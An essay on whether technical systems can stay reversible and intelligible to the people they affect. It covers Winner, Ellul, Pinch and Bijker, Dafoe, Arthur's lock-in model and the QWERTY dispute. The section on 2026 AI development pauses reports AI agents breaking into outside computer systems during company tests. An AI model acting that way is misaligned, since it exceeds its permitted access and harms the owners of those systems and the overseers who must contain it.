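# Whether complex technical systems can be designed to stay reversible and intelligible to the people they affect

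## The question and Winner's three rules

Power grids, motorways, telephone networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) shape many of the conditions in which people live, including people who had no part in choosing or designing them. Political theorists and philosophers of technology have long asked whether engineers could build such systems so that a society can later change its mind about them and the people living with them can understand how they work. A system is reversible if somebody can stop, change or withdraw it without unbearable expense or disruption, and remedy its effects as far as possible. It is intelligible if a given person understands it well enough for a given purpose, such as using, judging or contesting it. The affected people are all those who bear its consequences, whether or not they use, own or run it.

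In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner reduced the demand to three rules for building technology. He states them in about a page near the end of a long book, then explains over several pages why he finds them less than compelling.

### Three rules and a companion proposal

Winner comes to the rules reluctantly. After more than three hundred pages of diagnosis he remarks that readers will now expect recommendations, and he gives his in the conditional, as things he could say. Engineers could look for new technical forms. The people who will live with a technology could take part in planning, building and controlling it. Society could recover what he takes to be an ancient sense of which means suit which circumstances, including the ability to turn a technology down. And builders could follow some definite principles:

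1. Technologies should have a scale and structure "immediately intelligible to nonexperts".
2. They should have "a high degree of flexibility and mutability", so that they do not leave a rigid and permanent mark on people's lives.
3. People should judge technologies by how much dependence they create, and rate those that create more of it as inferior.

The word "immediately" makes the rule on intelligibility very strict. It excludes any system that a layperson would have to study to master, and that includes most important systems. The rule on dependence is milder because it only ranks systems by how much dependence they create. A town following it would prefer the water supply that created less dependence, but would not have to give up piped water.

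Winner's reason for the rule on dependence connects all three. He argues that people who must rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are in no position to change them. A pumping station may be easy to modify in principle, but if a whole town depends on it for water and nobody there knows how it works, people will leave it alone. In an endnote to the proposals, Winner refers readers to Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born social critic who argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that people need tools they can use for their own purposes without the permission of experts. The worry about dependence dates back at least to 1781, when, as Winner recounts in his essay collection *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Thomas Jefferson warned that manufacturing would make Americans dependent and therefore servile.

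Winner's companion proposal, participation, responds to the complaint that the people modern technologies affect have little or no control over their design or operation. He wanted planning, construction and control to be as open as possible to those who will live with the results. When his book came out, an institution that could try this already existed. Congress had set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and friendly outsiders pressed the office to include ordinary citizens in its work. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner (2021) recalls that their proposals "never made much headway". At the meetings he attended, experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables. Around them sat observers, often from business firms, whose general attitude, as he remembers it, was that Congress should not limit companies' plans. A new Republican majority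 ended the office's funding in 1995. This is one participant's recollection of one office. He adds that similar bodies have flourished in several European countries, so the American failure may reflect American politics more than any flaw in the idea.

### Why these are political rules

Winner treats the three rules as political because he holds that technology "in a true sense is legislation", though an engineer might read them as a preference for small, simple, adjustable machines.

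He sets this claim against the approach behind the environmental law, consumer protection and technology assessment of the 1970s. In that approach, analysts estimate a technology's risks and costs, and politicians then argue over how to distribute the benefits and costs. In their view, technology *needs* legislation, meaning rules to limit its side effects. Winner objects that this accounting leaves out how a technology arranges daily life, much as statutes do, by shaping how people travel, whom they take orders from at work, and what they can no longer do without. He argues that new technologies add up to a constitution that grows piece by piece with hardly any public debate, and he compares the public to delegates who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787.

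Winner's best worked example came later, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), which describes the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with hand picking, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large, concentrated farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner is careful to say that nobody plotted this, but a legislature would have had to debate a bill with the same effects before passing it. Lawyers for the farm workers sued the university only after the machines were already in use.

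The parallel with law explains the rules. Citizens expect to be able to read and repeal a law, and they need enough independence from those who administer it to dare to try. The parallel also explains why Winner refuses to let efficiency settle the matter. He observes that the public will consider limiting a technology on about five grounds: danger to health or safety, exhaustion of a vital resource, damage to the environment, threats to species and wilderness, and exaggerated social strain. Opacity, irreversibility and dependence are not among them. Amory Lovins, an advocate of small-scale renewable energy, had argued that the socially better energy system was also the cheaper one, and Winner asked what Lovins would have said if it had been more expensive. The same question applies to the three rules, since a simpler or more adjustable design may well cost more. If people follow the rules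 only when doing so adds no cost, they are treating them as engineering preferences.

The analogy with law has limits, since a statute has a text and a procedure for repeal, and a tomato harvester has neither. Many social scientists would add that the economic system around a machine, rather than the machine itself, governs people, so reform should start with that system. Winner accepts this as a corrective and denies only that it explains everything. His own earlier book raises a more awkward problem. In it he wrote that the decision to use a technology at all matters far more than how it is used. If so, rules about design will seldom matter much. By 1986 he had softened his position, arguing that some technologies leave wide room for different designs with different social results, while others leave almost none. The atom bomb is his clearest case of the second kind, since whoever keeps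 one needs a rigid chain of command. The only way to follow the rule on mutability in that case is to decide against building the bomb.

Winner also holds that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology first appears, and that this freedom vanishes "for all practical purposes" once equipment, investment and habit have become fixed around the early decisions. That is probably too strong, as his own material suggests. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements shut them out of public life, and designers then reworked a wide range of them, long after the early decisions.

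Researchers have since applied the argument to AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites Winner's remark that latitude is greatest early on as the reason for studying the first American hearings on AI oversight, in 2023 and 2024. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is close to his view of technology as legislation. It argues that AI already governs, and that people who cannot see who wrote a system's rules, or how to get a credible review of a decision, may reject the system even if it works well.

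### Winner's doubts

Winner concedes that his proposals sound utopian and unreal, and that he may only have been talking nonsense. His main reason is that existing technologies are already entrenched. Their apparatus takes up the space, their techniques shape how people think and behave, and their organisations give the whole society its pattern. He notices that the people most hopeful about reform tend to put their faith in future systems, which lets them avoid dealing with the ones already running. He takes the counterculture of the late 1960s as a warning. Its members changed their clothes, music and language but left every practical network intact, and company managers soon adopted their bell-bottoms.

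He also thinks that nobody would know how to proceed, because engineers have no living body of knowledge about how to build for a different kind of life. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines who divided technologies into authoritarian and democratic ones, had urged a return to small-scale craft. Winner answers that the world that supported those crafts has vanished.

Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist and former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, held the opposite view. He had written that people can tear down or modify technology at will because they made it. Winner calls this "almost pure fantasy". In practice, he says, societies keep adding technologies and eventually junk some obsolete parts, but they hardly ever consider taking down a working system. He does draw one suggestion from Seaborg, that people might disconnect a system for a while to learn what it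 does to them.

The claim about missing knowledge describes the 1970s, and better design methods could overturn it. The problem of existing systems will remain, because any reformer has to start when people already rely on them.

### Which kind of reversal, and whose understanding

In his rule on mutability, Winner says that machines should be flexible and that they should not leave an irreversible imprint on people's lives. A machine can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. In the mid-1880s the managers of Cyrus McCormick's reaper works in Chicago installed pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, on whose account Winner relies, McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By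 then the union was gone, and removing the machines did not bring it back.

So stopping a system, changing it, withdrawing it for good and undoing its effects are four separate things, and an electricity grid allows some of them more easily than others. Operators can cut the current in a line within seconds. Changing the grid takes longer, but utilities regularly move lines and replace power stations. Winner points out that even after a company has won permission for a new power line, people can still fight over its route and the design of its towers. He also notes that a single system may be flexible in some respects and completely intractable in others. The voltage at the wall socket is a fair example of an intractable feature, since manufacturers have built the country's appliances around it. Withdrawing the grid from a modern city is close to unthinkable, because the water pumps and hospitals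 would stop too. Some of the grid's effects are also irreversible. A utility can pay a shopkeeper for food that spoiled in a blackout, but it can do nothing for a patient who died when a breathing machine lost power.

It also matters who can turn a system off. A household can turn off its own supply at the fuse box, but a farmer with a pylon in her field cannot turn off the line above it, and she may not even be a customer of the company that owns it.

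Understanding varies between people in a similar way. The designer of a substation knows why it has the layout it has. The operator needs to know the present load on each line but can work without much of the designer's knowledge. A regulator follows tariffs and investment plans. The householder knows how to use a socket but usually has no idea why the lights went out, partly because the socket is so easy to use. Winner calls this concealed complexity, meaning intricate relations that designers have moved inside a device, out of public view. The farmer needs to know why the company chose the route and to have some way to dispute its reasons. Winner writes of "nonexperts" in one sentence and of those whom a system is likely to affect in the next, as though they were the same people. But a retired electrical engineer who lives under a power line is not a layperson, and her only difficulty may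 be that nobody will show her the file.

Understanding a system doesn't give people the power to reverse it, either. It is easy to understand how a hydroelectric dam works, but no one can restore the village under its reservoir. Reversing a system also doesn't always require understanding it, since someone who knows nothing about circuits can flip a breaker.

Several other writers worked on parts of this problem. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), warned around 1960 that people might understand what a fast machine was doing too late to stop it. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who commented on drafts of Winner's book, argued in 1976 that institutions had come to rely on programs that nobody understood any longer. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked in 1980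 how to keep decisions about technology correctable, given that a technology is easy to change before its harms are known and hard to change afterward. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law whose *The Technological Society* Winner cites repeatedly, took the most radical position of the group. He held that technical development follows its own requirements and escapes human direction, in which case design rules would not help much.

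## Whether technical development escapes human direction

Winner's three rules are useful only if people can steer technical development. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, Ellul argues that they no longer can. If he is right, an engineer who tries to build a system that laypeople can understand, or that a town can later abandon, will lose to someone who builds a more efficient one.

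### Ellul's argument

Ellul uses *technique* to mean any method developed rationally for the sake of efficiency. The term covers propaganda, police work and office administration as well as machines.

Ellul argues that once engineers have measured the alternatives and found the most efficient one, there is nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. The person who appears to choose only records a result, which a machine could do just as well. Ellul calls this automatism. Competition puts the same pressure on people who would rather keep their older methods, since a politician who relies on flair or a general who relies on tradition will lose to an opponent with a proper technique. His examples are Lenin's methods of political organisation and the German army under Hitler, which by his reckoning held out for three years against an enemy about five times as strong.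 In his account, people who want to avoid losing have to adopt the technical method and give up the freedom to do otherwise.

New techniques also create problems that require further techniques. When households install waste-disposal units in their kitchen sinks, the waste pollutes rivers. Bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break it down, so engineers must find a way to add oxygen to the water. Ellul thinks most technical progress happens this way, through thousands of small improvements by people who are each solving an immediate problem. He argues that individual genius matters less and less, noting that researchers in five countries had reached almost the same point in atomic physics by 1939. His two laws of technical progress are that it is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it tends to grow geometrically, since people can combine each new technique with existing ones.

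Ellul's last step is to argue that technique "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation". Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, treated a factory as a closed whole, so that what it made and why were questions outside its design. Ellul sees the same attitude everywhere. Police officers who want to be efficient, he says, ask for independence and then care less about whether an action was legal than whether it worked. In his view, people let moralists judge moral problems but accept only technical criteria for technical ones. He expects governments that intervene for sentimental or theoretical reasons to have a negative effect or none. He regards competent intervention as a political technique, so it only combines one technique with another.

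This is a particular problem for the rule on mutability. Ellul describes a machine, 28 metres long and costing $100,000, that produced cylinder heads for aircraft engines at a single stroke. When the required type of cylinder head changed, the machine became useless. He concludes that the more exactly an instrument fits one operation, the less usable it is for any other. But he applies his first law only to techniques taken together, and allows that any single technique may run into barriers. A society could therefore give up a particular machine or system without contradicting this law, as long as technical progress continued elsewhere.

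In the 1970s Winner quoted an enthusiast who thought it obvious that there would be supersonic transports, and then "Super SST's". Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003, and no airline has replaced it with another supersonic airliner. Ellul's law is consistent with this outcome only because it implies so little about any particular system that an affected person might want to stop.

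### What is wrong with it

Methods can be compared like numbers only after people have agreed on what to measure. A motorway may be the most efficient way to move people if planners count minutes of driving, and a poor one if they count land or deaths. Ellul partly recognises this. He mentions manufacturers who concentrated their plants as far as they could and then began to disperse them, and he explains that they had found the old arrangement less efficient "from another point of view". But his theory does not explain why they adopted that point of view. Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines, which were efficient only for breaking a union, are even harder to fit into his theory.

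The argument is also difficult to test, because Ellul can reconcile it with both successful and failed attempts to control a technology. If a government bans a pesticide and the ban works, he can say that the officials succeeded because they used an administrative technique. If the ban fails, he can say that they acted on sentiment.

Ellul does badly when he makes a definite prediction. He reports that capitalist firms buy up the patents on new machines and leave them unused, and that buyers acquired the machines of England's largest glass factory in 1933 and destroyed them. He took this as a sign that capitalism was obstructing technical progress and that progress would therefore crush it. Instead, capitalism outlasted the Soviet economy, which Rubinstein, a writer Ellul cites, considered superior because it adopted all technical progress. Ellul's examples also show owners deliberately holding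 back better machines that would have lost them money, which is a kind of human direction, though an unattractive one.

Early readers had a more general complaint. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, describes a conference's response to an essay setting out Ellul's view. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but objected that Ellul had made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a related habit among philosophers who come to the subject from the humanities, who tend to treat technology as a single thing and not look inside it. The criticism has some force, because Ellul so often makes "technique" the subject of his verbs. But as Winner points out, Ellul holds that people still want, think and decide at every stage, although long adaptation to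 technique has corrupted what they want.

These objections barely weaken one part of the argument, the point about rivals. That point requires only that people who decline an advantage have to compete with people who accept it, whether or not there is a single best method and whatever technology is.

### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

Winner accepts much of Ellul's description but looks for ordinary causes. He compares the situation to a car with somebody at the wheel who misunderstands their relation to the car.

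He takes his best illustration from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, now usually called the Skolt Sámi, who herded reindeer in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district and used it for fishing trips. The herders soon saw that snowmobiles would let them round up the reindeer in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals close together. The reindeer went wild again. The herds shrank, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Families needed cash to buy and maintain the machines, and many sold their animals and stopped herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

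The Skolts chose the snowmobile freely and for a good reason, but they did not choose the changes that followed. Winner calls this process drift. People adopt technologies for narrow purposes, and the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. He says that "unintended consequences" are "not *not* intended", since innovators rarely plan to prevent them. People know that a new machine will do more than its makers intended, and most welcome this because the extra effects have often been good. Winner therefore speaks of a voluntary determinism, since a society that drifts has partly agreed to do so.

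Drift concerns the effects of using a technology. Winner uses another term, the technological imperative, for what people must supply before the technology will work at all. A car is of little use without roads, fuel and mechanics. Winner quotes the historian David Landes's account of the industrial revolution, in which textile machinery increased the demand for coal and iron, and moving these and the finished goods then required railways and steamships. If people want a result and have settled on a means to it, they have to provide whatever the means requires. This necessity soon acquires moral force. Once homes and hospitals run on electricity, an opponent of a new power station looks malicious or mad. Winner also doubts that people can avoid the problem by choosing more carefully at the start, because they often don't know what a technology will require until they have it.

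In the third process, reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the technical means available. In a small example from American schools in the 1970s, computers could mark multiple-choice tests cheaply but not essays, so the main college entrance examination did not require any writing. An official of the testing organisation told a reporter that teachers would therefore stop asking for it. The method of measurement changed what schools tried to achieve, although nobody had decided that writing mattered less.

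Winner thinks that large organisations do this on a larger scale. They control their markets, influence the agencies that regulate them, and look for new missions when they have finished the old ones. After the Moon landings, the American space agency NASA proposed shuttles, planetary missions and colonies on asteroids, and the underlying argument each time was that the country should not break up such a capable team. The example is convincing, though Winner sometimes writes as if the "system" had decided to survive. Administrators, contractors and engineers with careers to protect made the decisions, and members of Congress could have refused them. They pursued their ends quite effectively, but their work was no longer tied to the original purpose or controlled by the public that had agreed to pay for it.

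That distinction runs through his whole version. He admits that designers and shipowners make real choices, and says that "a relative few are able to make choices that bind the many". So technical development may escape the direction of most people while a few direct parts of it. For the same reason, he prefers to call the condition "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", since a sleepwalker can wake up. In his own discussion of the Frankenstein story, he emphasises that Victor Frankenstein ran away from his creation and had no plan for its life among human beings. On that reading, the disaster came from neglect, which people can remedy.

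Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to believe that a technology is obligatory or unavoidable. This belief can help make itself true, because people who think that nobody can stop a technology have no reason to organise against it, and its promoters then meet less resistance.

### The case for human choice

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case against determinism in a 1984 essay on how social groups shape scientific facts and technical artefacts. Taking the bicycle as their example, they showed that people in the 1870s disagreed about what the high-wheeled bicycle was for. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast, difficult and a little dangerous. Women in long skirts and older riders thought it unsafe and could hardly mount it. Each group had different problems with the bicycle, and each problem suggested different changes to the design. These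 disagreements are easy to miss in hindsight, when the high-wheeler looks like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle and engineers seem to have gradually found the one best design.

The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement could end. Its inventor offered it as a cure for vibration, and sporting cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it. When riders on air tyres began to win races, these cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. The argument stopped even though the two groups wanted the tyre for different reasons. Pinch and Bijker call this closure. In their view, an artefact stays open to several interpretations until the groups involved settle on one, and the winning design seems to have been the best all along only after they have settled. This reverses Ellul's explanation, in which people adopt a method because it works best. Pinch and Bijker reply that what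 counts as working best is one of the things people were arguing about.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that users can redirect a system even after its designers have finished it. In the early 1980s the French telephone administration gave subscribers small free terminals, known as Minitel, so that they could look up telephone numbers and consult official and commercial information. Hackers altered one of the early information services so that users could send messages to one another. Other services copied the idea, and soon large numbers of people were using the network to chat, flirt and look for partners under false names. By the mid-1980s messaging had become one of the main uses of a system that its planners had designed for retrieving information.

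The case is strong evidence that a system's design does not determine how people use it, but weaker evidence that users control the system. Users changed what the terminals were for, but they didn't own the network or set its charges, and the telephone administration collected revenue from every minute of conversation. A person who objected to the whole scheme, for example because it was replacing the printed directory, gained nothing from being able to send messages on it.

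Winner answered the constructivists in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that they studied how groups shape a technology but neglected what it later does to people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A historian finds the groups that left a record in the debate over a technology, and may miss those whom the powerful kept out or who never had a chance to speak. Pinch and Bijker could reply that their study of the bicycle included people who did not ride, such as women whom the high bicycle excluded. The objection still applies to cases like the Californian tomato harvester. Researchers and large growers developed the machine together, and the farm workers whose jobs it eliminated appear in its history mainly as plaintiffs.

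Winner explained in 1977 why this happens so often. American political theory assumed that people notice when something threatens their interests, form a group and bargain. With a new technology, they may notice only after the effects have taken hold, when they can ask for little more than compensation. Even a fully accurate constructivist account of such a case may describe a process over which most of the affected people had no influence. It shows that somebody could have chosen differently, which is enough to refute strict determinism, but it does not show that the people affected could have done so.

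### Selection by competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested that constructivists and determinists may both be right, because they are often looking at different scales. Researchers who study one workshop or one decade see quarrels, accidents and choices, while those who study many countries over several centuries see that nearly all of them ended up with firearms, railways and electric power, whatever their inhabitants valued.

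His explanation for the larger pattern, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, resembles natural selection. States and firms try out different technologies and ways of organising people around them, for many reasons. Some combinations bring military or economic advantage, and those who have them conquer or outsell their neighbours, who then copy them or decline. This can happen even if no one prefers the result. A government may dislike a weapon and build it anyway because it expects a rival to do so. Over time, the arrangements that help their owners compete survive, and human preferences affect the outcome only where competition leaves a choice.

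This is close to what Ellul said about the general and the politician, without his claim that technique has escaped all outside judgment. It also partly explains the Skolt case, in which the herders who mastered the machines and the money economy prospered while others gave up herding. But it explains only some features of technology. Competition may push every country to adopt motor transport but still leave the design of its buses open. The explanation also applies only where there are competitors. French users of Minitel had a good deal of freedom partly because a state administration ran the network without a serious rival. The World Wide Web later drew its users away, and the company that had inherited the system closed it in 2012.

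The account explains nothing if a historian identifies advantageous technologies only by looking at which ones survived. For it to be useful, historians must specify beforehand what gives an advantage and to whom. Unlike the other accounts, it predicts that people who want to hold back an advantageous technology will lose heavily by doing so alone, and will find it much easier if their rivals are bound by the same restriction.

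### The pauses of 2026

AI is a good test of that prediction because several leaders of the top AI companies have said publicly that the pace of development worries them. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* asks which warnings about a new technology lead to concerted action and which people ignore, and the companies provided some evidence on this question in 2026.

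Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear example of Dafoe's point, because the policy itself made restraint depend on the position of rivals.

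Yet later in the year both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work after their AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models. It also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September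 2026).

These decisions count against Ellul's automatism. The companies stopped even though their methods worked, competitors were using similar ones, and they had strong financial reasons to continue. A follower of Ellul could reply that engineers and managers inside the companies made the decisions, and that OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of having additional safeguards. On this view the safeguards are, like the oxygen in the rivers, one more technique to deal with the trouble that earlier techniques caused. The pauses show that people can stop such work for a time, but not that anybody outside the companies could have made them stop, and none of the companies withdrew the models that customers were already using.

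They also fit Winner's picture of sleepwalking badly. He thought silence was the mark of technological politics, but by September people were arguing loudly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and employees wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. Neither chief executive promised to slow down alone. One would expect this difference from Dafoe's argument, since admitting evaluators disadvantages a company far less in a race than slowing down does.

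OpenAI's second pause appears to count against his argument. The company stopped training its latest models without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, and Google announced a new frontier model within days. But selection works over years, so a pause of a few weeks is too short to show its effect. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may also lose customers or attract regulators, so stopping may have been the better commercial choice.

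The calls for coordination have so far produced promises and talks. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step obliges a company to slow down, and Trump has said that the country will not be "putting on brakes". Constructivists can fairly point out that the outcome is still open and that people are visibly negotiating it. However, the negotiators are mostly executives and heads of government, so Winner's 1993 complaint still applies.

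The remaining difficulty with his design rules is practical, since following them may put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Competition gives nobody a reason to avoid an intelligible or reversible design that is as cheap and capable as the alternative. But if the design is slower or weaker, a company that adopts it alone is in the same position as one that pauses alone, and will probably want to know first whether its competitors have to do the same.

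## How a system becomes hard to reverse

Many organisations already run a system that they would not choose today but cannot easily reverse. Reversing a system here means replacing or withdrawing it. A technology becomes entrenched when other systems, habits and interests grow around it and make it hard to change.

### What holds a system in place

The simplest cause is money already spent. Suppose an old power station costs 3 pence per unit of electricity to run, while a new one would cost 2 pence to run and 2 pence to build. The owner keeps the old station because its construction is already paid for, and 3 pence is less than the 4 pence total for a new one. When the old station wears out, she will have to pay for construction either way, so she will choose the newer design. Sunk capital can therefore delay a change for decades, but it becomes less of an obstacle as the equipment ages.

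Benefits that grow with the number of users last longer. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, and even a machine that its owner uses alone may improve as more are sold, because manufacturers learn from experience and spread their costs over more units. The economist W. Brian Arthur suggests in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that the petrol car may have beaten steam, its rival in the 1890s, in this way. Petrol seems to have pulled ahead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers switched to petrol. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that a properly developed steam car might have been as good or better, though he advises caution about such claims.

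A system also becomes harder to reverse as other systems are built to fit it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia article on economic history, gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Even a company that could afford to relay its track to a better gauge could not do so alone without cutting itself off from neighbouring railways.

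A system also becomes hard to reverse when organisations depend on it for jobs, budgets and standing. Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, used the term "technological momentum" for a large system's tendency to keep going in the direction set by its people, equipment and institutions. In a 1969 article he followed the German chemists who had learned before the First World War to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. After the war their company had trained staff and expensive plant, so it looked for other uses for hydrogen. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed it a price and a market.

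Hughes argued that people can shape a young system fairly easily, and that the system shapes them more as it matures and gains momentum. He did not think this momentum put a system beyond human control, since a strong enough outside force could still change its course. His claim is more modest than Ellul's, and historians can check it case by case.

Unruh argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had developed together, so cleaner alternatives faced obstacles in government policy as well as in the market. Solar and wind power have since spread rapidly, but only after years of government subsidies.

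### How chance can pick the winner

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a small model to study the second of these causes, the benefits that grow with use. In the model, people who need to replace a worn-out machine arrive one at a time. Each picks technology A or technology B, whichever is worth more to her at that moment, and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

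Suppose that people in the first group value A at 10 and B at 8, that people in the second group value A at 8 and B at 10, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A newcomer from the second group then compares

- A: 8 + 0.1 × (number of people who have chosen A)
- B: 10 + 0.1 × (number of people who have chosen B)

She picks A if 0.1 times A's lead is greater than 2, which means a lead of more than 20. At exactly 20 she is indifferent. Once A is 21 ahead, both groups choose it and every choice lengthens the lead, so no later newcomer has a reason to pick B. The same happens for B if it gets 21 ahead.

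Until the lead reaches a threshold, it moves up or down by one with each arrival, with equal probability. This is a random walk, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the two thresholds as absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one never comes back. From an even start, each technology has an equal chance of winning. If A gets seven ahead, its chance rises to about two in three, although neither technology has any more natural supporters than before. With these numbers, the contest lasts a little over 400 arrivals on average, and after a run of that length the winner has only about 52 per cent of users. Someone who looked at the market much later, when nearly everyone used A, would probably look for the qualities that made it superior.

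A government that wants the next newcomer to choose B must pay her slightly more than the extra value she would get from A, which depends on her own preference and on how far A is ahead.

| A's lead | Payment to someone who prefers B | Payment to someone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | more than 2 |
| 30 | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| 100 | more than 8 | more than 12 |
| 200 | more than 18 | more than 22 |

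Each extra adopter of A adds 0.1 to what the government must pay to win the next person for B. Each purchase of B cuts A's lead by only one and makes the next payment slightly smaller, so the government would have to keep paying. Bringing the lead down from 100 to 20 would cost about 480 in total, and this would only reopen the contest. Starting from a lead of 200 would cost about 1,990, so doubling the lead roughly quadruples the cost.

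Arthur concludes that once the market has locked in, a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large enough one may drive out the winner. Intervening near the start is far cheaper, but as Collingridge pointed out, that is when people know least about the consequences.

The result depends on benefits continuing to grow as more people adopt a technology. If the bonus from earlier adopters stopped growing at 1.5, it could never outweigh a natural preference worth 2, and both technologies would survive. Where popularity makes a technology more expensive, as when power companies use up the best sites for dams, newcomers tend to move towards the less popular option. Arthur also assumes that newcomers cannot wait and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

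Lock-in does not make people worse off overall in this example. Compared with a world in which B had won, each person who prefers B loses 2 and each person who prefers A gains 2. Arthur used different numbers to show a loss for everyone. Here everyone values A at 10 at first and at 20 after a hundred adoptions, while B starts at 4 and reaches 34. The first person sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after her, although all of them would have done better if the whole group had chosen B.

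### The dispute over the keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) argued that something like this had happened to the typewriter. In the late 1860s and early 1870s, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout now known as QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 such machines in the United States. Other inventors soon found ways to avoid jamming. Some sold typewriters with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, where the typist's fingers rest, held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

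David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s for the Remington keyboard. Typists had good reason to learn the layout that most offices used, and as more typists learned it, offices had more reason to buy machines that used it. Employers seldom paid for training, because a typist could take the skill to another job. Manufacturers had found cheap ways to change the order of the keys, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists already knew.

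David went further and said competition had standardised the industry on the "wrong system". August Dvorak and a colleague had patented a rival layout in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed on this layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), reporting virtually no support for the view that QWERTY is inferior. They later pointed out that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, which they considered rigged in his favour. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an introduction to the layout, also calls the Navy experiments biased at best.

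A better test came in the 1950s, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, asked Earle Strong whether it should retrain its typists. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong's typists needed about 100 hours of practice on Dvorak to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside equally able typists who stayed on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. A gain of that size might justify teaching the layout to a child who has never typed, but it would hardly justify retraining an office's staff.

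Most computers now offer Dvorak as a setting, so a typist who wants it no longer has to wait for employers or manufacturers. Few people have switched, as one would expect if the advantage is small or the habit is hard to break. The critics seriously weakened David's claim that the wrong system became the standard, but they did much less to weaken his account of how QWERTY spread, which could be true even if the keyboard is perfectly good.

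### When lock-in does harm

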